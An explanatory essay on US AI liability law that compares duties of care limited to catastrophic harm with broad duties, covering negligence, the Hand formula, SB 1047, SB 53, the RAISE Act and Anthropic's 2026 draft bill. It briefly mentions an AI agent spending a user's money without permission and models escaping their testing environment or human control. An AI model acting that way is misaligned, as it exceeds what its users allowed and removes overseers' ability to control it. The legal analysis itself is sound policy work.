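# Duties Limited to Catastrophic Harm and Duties Covering All Foreseeable Harms from AI Models

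## What a duty of care requires, and how a statute limits the harms it covers

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and surgeons owe one to patients. American courts have only recently begun to decide what duties the companies that train large AI models owe, to whom, and for which injuries, and legislators have started to write their own rules. Any statute that imposes a duty of care on these companies must specify which harms it covers. A narrow duty covers only catastrophes defined in the statute, usually by a number of deaths or by damage of $500 million or $1 billion. A broad duty covers foreseeable harms of any size, including everyday ones such as a single death or a fraud loss. Both kinds of duty use terms from negligence law.

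### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with careless injury. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things a plaintiff must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes, and the breach caused the injury. For example, a driver who looks at a phone breaches the duty of care that every motorist owes to others on the road. If the driver then hits a cyclist, the cyclist's broken leg is the injury. Causation has two parts. The collision would not have happened if the driver had not looked at the phone, and the connection is direct enough for a court to hold the driver responsible, which lawyers call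 proximate cause. Unlike negligence, strict liability, which applies to many claims over defective products, does not require proof of carelessness.

Claims for physical injury seldom fail for lack of a duty. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), its analysis of an early AI safety bill. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, also presumes that people owe such a duty. Zipursky (2009) explains in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* that courts may set the duty aside only for whole classes of cases and for a stated policy reason.

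Most disputes are therefore about breach, and the central question is whether the harm was foreseeable. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated harm of that general kind, whether or not the defendant did. Under the Restatement's commentary, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to learn how likely an injury is, so a developer that never tested a model for some danger could not defend itself by saying it didn't know of the danger if a careful developer would have tested. Under the Restatement, judges are also discouraged from throwing out cases because an injury was unforeseeable, and juries decide that question unless reasonable people could not differ.

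A careless defendant is not liable for every harm that follows. Zipursky discusses the standard example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent because the child might fire it. The father is not liable for the bruised foot because it did not result from that risk, since an unloaded gun would have done the same damage. Zipursky points out that dropping the gun is foreseeable, so requiring the harm to result from the risk that made the conduct careless is stricter than requiring foreseeability alone. The distinction also matters when a statute defines carelessness by reference to catastrophes.

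### The Hand formula

An unreasonable risk is one that a careful person would have reduced, given its likelihood, its severity and the burden of reducing it. The best-known statement of that comparison is Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and it sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended.

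Hand reduced the question to three variables: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Where a precaution lowers a risk without removing it, *P* stands for the reduction in probability. Hand said that the values depend on circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbor raises the danger, but an attendant cannot be expected to stay on the barge all the time. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The Restatement now states the same balance in words, but it weighs the *foreseeable* likelihood and severity of harm, so hindsight about the true odds does not decide the case.

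Suppose an AI developer can spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $5 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected loss, which is more than it costs, so a narrow duty and a broad duty both require it. Now suppose another $2 million safeguard would prevent 1,000 separate losses of $4,000 each. This would prevent $4 million of loss, also more than it costs, but only a broad duty requires it because a narrow duty does not count those losses. A narrow duty can also fail to require a safeguard that reduces catastrophic risk. If a single $6 million safeguard achieved both results, it would prevent $9 million of expected loss, and a broad duty would require it. A narrow duty would not, because it counts only the $5 million of catastrophic loss, which is less than the safeguard costs.

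This arithmetic is hard to apply to catastrophic harm. Hand could draw on more than a dozen earlier decisions about absent attendants and loose vessels, but nobody has a comparable record from which to estimate a 1-in-1,000 change in the odds of an AI catastrophe. Small losses do have a record, though some are trivial. Haykel (2025) recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. But the common law of negligence does not cover all small losses. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. A statute that counted the 1,000 losses of $4,000 might therefore go further than judges now do. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend the duty to economic and emotional injury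 when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

Legislators can also weigh costs against risks differently from Hand. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, that test compares the model's total benefits with its total catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits would therefore pass without the $2 million safeguard against $5 million of expected loss. Hand's formula compares each precaution's cost with the loss it prevents, so it would require the safeguard however useful the model was.

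### Five choices that limit the harms

A drafter who wants a narrow duty has to decide the type of harm, its minimum size, the causal route from the model to the harm, the rule for adding incidents together, and the exclusions. The main American texts differ on all five. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, used the term "critical harm", as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a bill that has not passed. California's later statute, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses "catastrophic risk", and the FRONTIER Act largely copies its definition.

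| Text | Minimum size | Link between model and harm | Adding incidents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" (no number) or, for some types, $500 million | Caused or materially enabled | Counts a series of cyberattacks as one |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Materially contributed | Single incident only |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as SB 53 | Materially contributed | Single incident only |
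| SB 3444 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled | No rule stated |

A limit on the type of harm can exclude a disaster that easily meets the size requirement. All four texts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as some crimes that a model commits with little or no human supervision, but the crimes vary. SB 53 lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, along with cyberattacks and any evasion of human control. If an unsupervised model ran a chemical plant negligently and an explosion killed 200 people, SB 53 would probably not cover the deaths, because the negligence would not amount to murder or assault. SB 3444 might cover them, because it includes crimes of negligence.

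How a model contributes to a harm matters because, in many of the feared cases, a person carries out the final act. A model materially enables harm when it contributes substantially to something another person does, such as when it guides a terrorist through producing a pathogen. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of SB 1047 required that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The final bill replaced that test with "caused or materially enabled" and addressed part of the same concern through an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

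A statute's rules on adding incidents together determine how it treats harm that is small in each instance but large in total. For example, an unsupervised AI agent might swindle 300,000 people out of $4,000 each, or $1.2 billion altogether. That would exceed the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 only if the whole campaign counted as a single incident. The statute does not define "incident", so a court or an agency would have to decide whether it did.

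The laws agree more on exclusions than on the other choices. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York's law and the one Illinois enacted in July 2026 do the same, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whether to exclude losses in share value is less settled. A California State Assembly analysis describes an amendment to SB 53 that exempted loss of equity value. The enacted definition contains no such exemption, but the FRONTIER Act has one. Without it, a software failure that did little physical damage could count as a billion-dollar event because investors sold the victim's stock.

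### The risk to guard against and the harm that has to happen

A risk threshold defines what a developer must guard against before anything has gone wrong, while an outcome threshold defines what must have happened before anyone can sue or collect a penalty. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely, as they do in SB 1047.

The bill set a high threshold for risk. It required reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk. A developer could break that rule by releasing a model even if nobody was hurt. The threshold for civil penalties was far lower. The state could collect them for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, with no minimum amount, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that could help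 people make nerve agents on a large scale, and one user fatally poisoned a neighbor with its help. The developer failed to guard against mass casualties, but the single death would have been enough for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

If a user had died because the same model misstated a drug dose, the developer's carelessness about nerve agents would have had little to do with the death, and the reasoning in the loaded-gun example suggests that no penalty would have applied. The bill also listed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, and did not require prior harm for them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2024 draft had made even injunctions available only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

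By contrast, ordinary negligence law sets no minimum on the risk or the injury, but it does require an injury. A developer whose carelessness almost kills a thousand people is not liable in negligence if, by luck, nobody is harmed.

### Four uses of one definition

A definition of catastrophe does not by itself create a duty of care. Legislators have paired nearly identical definitions with provisions that have very different effects.

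SB 1047's definition of the harms it covered set the scope of a duty of care, while SB 53's sets the scope of disclosure and reporting. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The legislature's findings mention developers "taking due care", but the operative sections do not require it. Illinois will impose similar duties from January 2028. A reporting rule can also apply to events far smaller than the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) must be reported if it results in a death or a single bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act removes that condition for both theft of weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill by a non-lawyer, interprets loss of control to include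 any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

A third use is to authorize the government to block or shut down a model. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes his proposal to let the federal government shut down rogue models before they cause catastrophic harm. A government can also block models without defining harm. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarizes a Senate bill that would ban the deployment of any advanced system whose developer stayed out of a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, objects that Congress had not explicitly authorized that kind of control over releases.

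The remaining use of the definition is as a liability shield, a rule that protects a developer from suit if it meets stated conditions. Haykel calls this general kind of immunity a "carrot", which a legislature offers in return for audits or disclosure. Under SB 3444, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, so negligence would no longer be enough. Because the threshold here applies to the outcome, the shield oddly depends on the number of deaths. If a careless release led to 99 deaths in a biological attack, the families could still sue for negligence under ordinary law. With one more death, the shield would apply and their negligence claims would fail. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois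 General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page. Congress has moved slowly too. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Who may sue is a separate choice from which harms count. SB 1047 gave enforcement of its narrow duty to the state attorney general and left all other legal claims in place. A legislature could instead let injured people sue under the same narrow duty (a private right of action), or it could adopt a broad duty that only the attorney general enforces. SB 1047's drafters seem to have anticipated private suits at one stage, because the March 2024 version required a new state agency to propose model jury instructions for suits by individuals injured by a model's hazardous capability.

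## The case for a duty limited to catastrophic harm

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a narrow duty, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lawmakers in California, New York and Congress have continued to single out catastrophes, but most of their bills use the definition for something other than a duty of care. That complicates the case for a narrow duty, because a limit to catastrophes may make less sense for a light obligation than for a heavy one.

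### SB 1047 and the dispute over early enforcement

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and adopt reasonable safeguards.

In the June 2024 version of the bill, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). In August, legislators replaced this central duty with a duty to take reasonable care. A court could have read "reasonable assurance" as a promise about the model's safety, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct.

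The bill had four categories of critical harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- crimes that a model committed largely on its own, with the same minimum sizes;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

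In June the category for crimes covered only serious or violent felonies. The final bill extended it to any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The $500 million figure never applied to weapons, so a radiological device that made a business district unusable at a cost of $10 billion, but killed nobody, would have fallen outside the weapons category. The state would have had to rely on the catch-all category and argue that the harm was of comparable severity. The catch-all made the bill more likely to cover a disaster that nobody had imagined, but it also made the list less definite than supporters of a narrow duty usually want.

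The final bill excluded harm from information that was available elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause that harm, and harm unconnected to the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

Developers and the bill's supporters disagreed most about when the state could act. The June version still limited injunctions, damages and shutdowns to cases of harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the bill to rely much more on liability after the fact. In a letter to the legislature, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a LessWrong discussion, the company asked lawmakers to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". It argued that the state should not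 decide in advance which precautions companies had to take, because these catastrophes were still hypothetical and the industry was still working out best practices.

Legislators accepted part of this in August. The attorney general could still seek penalties after a single death and injunctions before any harm occurred, so some news coverage overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue before a catastrophe.

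### Lighter obligations in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only foreseeable and material risks of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's help with a weapon counts only if it is expert-level.

The penalties under SB 53 are much milder than those under SB 1047. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each failure to publish its safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalize what several leading companies already did voluntarily.

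A duty to follow one's own framework differs from a duty of care. If one developer promises ten kinds of safety test and runs eight, while a rival promises three and runs all three, SB 53 penalizes the more ambitious developer for breaking its promise. Under a duty of care, a court would ask which tests a careful company would have run, and the rival would probably face greater liability. SB 53 limits this problem somewhat by listing topics that every framework must address.

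New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Harm carried out by another person counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it and the other person's act was foreseeable and preventable.

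Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The amended act uses California's definition, which lowers the casualty threshold from at least 100 to more than 50, so it covers somewhat smaller disasters. It also drops the ban on deployment and therefore requires much less of developers.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

In September 2026, US senators were discussing a federal duty of care for catastrophes. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports, citing a Senate aide, that companies would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government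 would gain the power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers would have had to demonstrate care on request even if nothing had gone wrong, whereas in a negligence suit an injured person has to prove carelessness after an accident.

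Even people who wanted a narrow bill had not settled which catastrophes it should cover. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could help with sophisticated cyberattacks as well. Klobuchar referred more loosely to the greatest risks from AI models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that the negotiators also differed over how far the legislation should go.

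The House planned to sit for only one week before the November election, and the Senate for only three. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had reached a standstill by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that the committee could take one up only after the election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress.

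### Anthropic's draft of October 2026

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft defined catastrophic risk using figures from SB 53, but used them to restrict a government power. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

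TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal, under which the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before any order took effect. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would assess its models and report any catastrophic risk to the department within 72 hours. The department would then present its evidence to the court. Under the Senate proposal, by contrast, the government could block a model, and the company would have to go to court to undo the decision.

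Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

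| Text | Harm threshold | Types of harm | Exclusions | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a lightly supervised model; comparable grave harms | Information available elsewhere; other software's harms without a material contribution from the model; harms unconnected to the developer's conduct | Duty of reasonable care; ban on release at unreasonable risk |
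| SB 53 (in force 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and listed crimes; evasion of control | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software's harms without a material contribution from the model | Published framework; incident reports |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction; serious crimes by an unsupervised model | Another person's acts, unless foreseeable, preventable and substantially due to the developer | Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk; safety protocol |
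| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports |
| Senate proposal (September 2026) | No agreed figure | Biological and nuclear threats; possibly cyberattacks | No agreed list | Duty of care; federal power to block models |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Same figures as SB 53, and the risk must be imminent | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from the developer's control | None reported | Federal court may block a model at the Commerce Department's request |

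### Harm that nobody can repair afterwards

Negligence law works mainly by making careless companies compensate the people they injure, and the prospect of paying makes other companies more careful. Compensation requires survivors who can sue, courts that can hear them, and a defendant with enough money. An engineered pandemic could undermine all three, and a permanent loss of control over AI systems could leave nobody to bring a claim. The Assembly committee began its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies that listed human extinction among the possible results.

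Supporters of a narrow duty conclude that officials have to act before a catastrophic harm occurs. Acting early is intrusive, because officials have to examine a company's safety plans and may have to stop the sale of a product that has not hurt anyone. Supporters would accept that intrusion to prevent a pandemic but not a billing error, which the company can fix by refunding the customer and correcting the model. This difference is probably the best reason both to impose a duty and to limit it. The committee similarly appealed to proportion when it called a prohibition confined to extreme cases the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

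Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, relies on the same distinction when criticizing Anthropic's draft bill. Anthropic compared the bill's court procedure to emergency rules for workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that those dangers are ordinary and a regulator can weigh their harms against benefits, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI "cannot be undone". On that view, the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue about it afterwards.

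But the thresholds in the statutes do not follow the line between reparable and irreparable harm. A single death is as irreversible as 50 deaths, while the largest AI companies might be able to pay for a $1 billion property loss. A drafter guided by irreversibility would probably set a low threshold for deaths and a very high one for property loss. The argument is strongest for events that overwhelm courts or institutions, which are far larger than the smallest events the current definitions cover.

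Anthropic's 2024 letter shows that someone can worry about the same catastrophes and still prefer liability after the event to rules written in advance. It argues that if nobody yet understands which precautions work, such rules may require the wrong ones, while the threat of liability leaves the choice to the company. But liability deters a company only if it expects to be around to pay, so it offers little protection against the worst outcomes, which supporters of a narrow duty emphasize. By October 2026 Anthropic itself was proposing a heavily restricted power to block models before any harm occurred.

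### Instructions that a developer can follow

A general-purpose model can contribute to many kinds of harm. The employees' letter mentions entrenched inequality, manipulation, misinformation and loss of control. Other examples are phishing emails, bad legal advice and a wrong drug dose. Most of these are foreseeable in the legal sense, so limiting a duty to foreseeable harms would exclude few of them.

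The precautions can also conflict. A model that refuses all questions about drug doses will prevent some poisonings but be useless to a nurse who needs the information quickly. Under a broad duty, the developer has to weigh such trade-offs for thousands of uses, and may learn only years later whether a jury agrees. Supporters of a narrow duty say a broad one amounts to an instruction to be reasonable about everything. The company's engineers would know where to begin if they had a short statutory list.

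This argument has some merit, but other companies manage under broad duties. A carmaker can foresee many kinds of accident, but negligence law requires it to take only the precautions that pass Hand's test, and court decisions and industry standards gradually make that requirement more specific. An AI developer can also check whether a new filter reduces complaints about fraud, but it can't test precautions against pandemics this way.

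A catastrophe-only statute can also be unclear. SB 1047 did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties", and its fourth category of harm depended on a comparison with the other three. Anthropic complained that some of the RAISE Act's key definitions were so broad or unclear that a company would struggle to know how to comply. Whatever harms a statute covers, a developer still has to decide when a risk becomes unreasonable. A narrow duty requires that judgment for fewer kinds of harm, but it may make each judgment harder.

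### What tests can and cannot establish

A short list of harms also allows the state to require tests. The June version of SB 1047 would have required each developer to identify specific tests sufficient to provide reasonable assurance about critical harms and, from 2028, an accredited outside auditor to certify compliance. The committee said these assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and the procedures developers already claimed to follow. Anthropic made a similar point about SB 53, noting that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic itself had adopted comparable policies.

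Developers can test for the listed dangers partly because those dangers correspond to skills. To study whether a model helps people make biological weapons, evaluators can give one group of volunteers access to the model and another group only an internet connection, then compare their progress on a harmless substitute task. For cyberattacks, they can test whether a model can break into a simulated network. A developer could not run a comparable program for every foreseeable misuse.

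These tests measure what a model can do, however, and the statutes ask how likely a disaster is. Getting from one to the other takes assumptions. Let *N* be the number of groups that try to carry out a biological attack each year, *p*₀ the chance that any one of them succeeds without the model, and *p*₁ the chance with it. The expected number of additional attacks per year is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

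If 20 groups attempt an attack each year, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent, the model adds 0.1 attacks a year, or about one a decade. A study with volunteers can help estimate the change in probability, but not the number of groups, which has to be estimated from intelligence work and a good deal of guessing. The developer must then decide whether one attack a decade is an unreasonable risk under SB 1047 or a material one under SB 53, and neither text sets a numerical threshold.

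The list of harm types makes a narrow duty testable, and the casualty threshold matters little. A contagious pathogen that could kill 10 people could usually kill thousands, so a threshold of 10, 50 or 100 would lead to the same tests. The threshold matters more for cyberattacks and for crimes by unsupervised models, which vary widely in scale.

### Small developers

Supporters also argue that a narrow duty spares small companies. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and to versions that others had modified with very large amounts of additional training. The Assembly committee cited these limits in response to start-ups' fears about the cost of compliance. It also reassured people who build on open models, whose weights anyone can download, that the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer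 controlled. SB 53 uses the same threshold for operations and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Catastrophic harm is plausibly connected to large developers, because the most capable models have usually been the most expensive. But a legislature could limit a duty by company size without limiting the types of harm it covers, for example by imposing a broad duty and exempting every company below $500 million in revenue. Ordinary negligence law already applies to small developers, and a narrow statute does not change that.

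A size limit can also work against the purpose of a catastrophe law. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Falling costs would have made the problem worse. The June version allowed a state agency to revise the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, one that cost $400 million today would cost $100 million in two years, and a company that trained it then would have had no duty under the bill.

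### Whether a narrow bill is easier to pass

Many people who would welcome a broader law support a narrow one because they think it can pass. The record only partly supports them. SB 1047 was about as narrow as a duty of care could be, and the California Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1. But the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

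Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his own account in December 2026, and the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 reported it in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei had believed that a veto was almost certain if every large AI company opposed the bill, and he said that they all hated it far more than they usually hate legislation. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and called the governor. The governor vetoed the amended bill anyway.

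SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed after their sponsors had given up other provisions as well as coverage of everyday harms. SB 53 has no duty of care, and New York dropped its deployment ban. Both laws combine a narrow definition with light obligations, so their passage does not show that the narrow definition was the deciding factor. The Senate talks stalled even though the negotiators were discussing only catastrophic risks, which suggests that a narrow definition was not enough. A broad duty would presumably have fared even worse there, since Cruz described his aim as addressing biological and nuclear threats, but the negotiators never tried one.

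A modest law may still lead to a stronger one. Amodei said that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted tougher bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes it helped Illinois enact the strongest law in the country. But a modest federal law might make stronger rules harder to pass if it displaced state laws. Hashim makes this complaint about Anthropic's draft, which would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law while giving the Commerce Department no authority to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so that only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

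### The objection to putting a number on deaths

Most of the public anger at Anthropic's draft concerned its threshold. Truthdig titled its article *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). TechSpot remarked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently wasn't a problem. In Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics objected that technology companies would dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

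The "free kills" charge is wrong if taken literally, because the draft's threshold concerned predicted harm and nobody had to die before the government could act. Civic Shout's *Tell Congress*, a petition against the draft, concedes this but asks why regulators should have to predict a catastrophe of that size before taking preventive action. It adds that nobody would let drug companies decide how many people must be harmed before a regulator could withdraw a drug.

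Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that it did not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that setting a threshold means accepting smaller harms, just as a police force can assign a special squad to murders without tolerating assaults. If a model contributed to 30 deaths, the families could still sue under state law, which Cimino said the draft preserved.

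The argument for a duty limited to catastrophic harm is weaker if only the body enforcing that duty can act against a model. TechSpot reports that, under the draft, no other federal department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Cimino said that export controls and national security powers would remain. Both statements could be true if export controls do not count as a suspension. But the administration had used export controls in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models out of public access, so a court might well have had to decide whether they count. Hashim reports that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

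The figure borrowed from California also has a different effect in Anthropic's draft. Setting the threshold too high does little harm in a disclosure law like SB 53, but much more in a law about who may stop a release. SB 53 does not require a developer to cover a risk of 40 deaths in its published framework. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not have asked a court to block a model that posed that risk, even if the deaths were imminent and nearly certain.

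Any sharp threshold also distorts comparisons between precautions. Suppose only incidents with more than 50 deaths count as catastrophic. An emergency shutdown system that limited an incident to 45 deaths instead of 60 would be credited with preventing a catastrophe, although it saved only 15 lives. Preventing a 45-death incident entirely would save three times as many lives but earn no credit. Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that nobody can predict an AI incident to within 15 deaths, so a developer worried about large incidents will usually adopt safeguards that prevent smaller ones too. This reply is stronger for weapons than for cyberattacks, because an attack on hospital computers might foreseeably kill 30 patients and cost $400 million, with little chance of anything larger.

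A drafter could leave out the numerical threshold, as SB 1047 did for casualties. A court might well treat 30 deaths as mass casualties, but a developer would not know that before the ruling, and certainty is one of the main attractions of a narrow duty. Lowering the threshold would keep the certainty but cover more incidents, including some with little connection to the dangers that persuaded legislators to act.

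A lower threshold would not have removed the other obstacles in Anthropic's draft. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would have had to establish that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, a standard that Mowshowitz called an "absurdly high bar". Even with a threshold of 10 deaths, the department would have had to prove all this to a judge who did not have to defer to its experts. These requirements matter far more than the number for a biological weapon, because the expected deaths would usually exceed any of the proposed thresholds.

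Mowshowitz says the thresholds came from bargaining, with people worried about AI pushing for lower figures and industry for higher ones. He thinks recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, have strengthened the case for lower figures. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Amodei said in December that he had not read the draft, and he accepted responsibility for its overly broad preemption language and for packaging it so that it looked like a complete bill.

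## The case for a duty covering every foreseeable harm

Anthropic defended its threshold of more than 50 deaths partly by saying its draft did not absolve companies of liability for smaller incidents. Supporters of a broad duty think existing law does too little for victims of those incidents, and they want Congress to spell out what developers owe them. Their main proposals are the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, a much longer draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, and the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a draft that October. All three would apply to harms far below the catastrophic thresholds, but none covers every harm a developer could foresee.

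### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, treats AI systems as products and builds on product liability, the part of tort law under which people sue the makers of faulty goods. The bill defines harm by what happens to the victim. This includes physical injury, illness and death, damage to property other than the product itself, financial or reputational injury, psychological harm, and losses that follow from any of these, such as a widow's loss of her husband's companionship. The bill sets no minimum, so a family could sue over one death and a customer over a $40 loss. It also covers purely financial losses, which courts are often reluctant to compensate in ordinary negligence cases.

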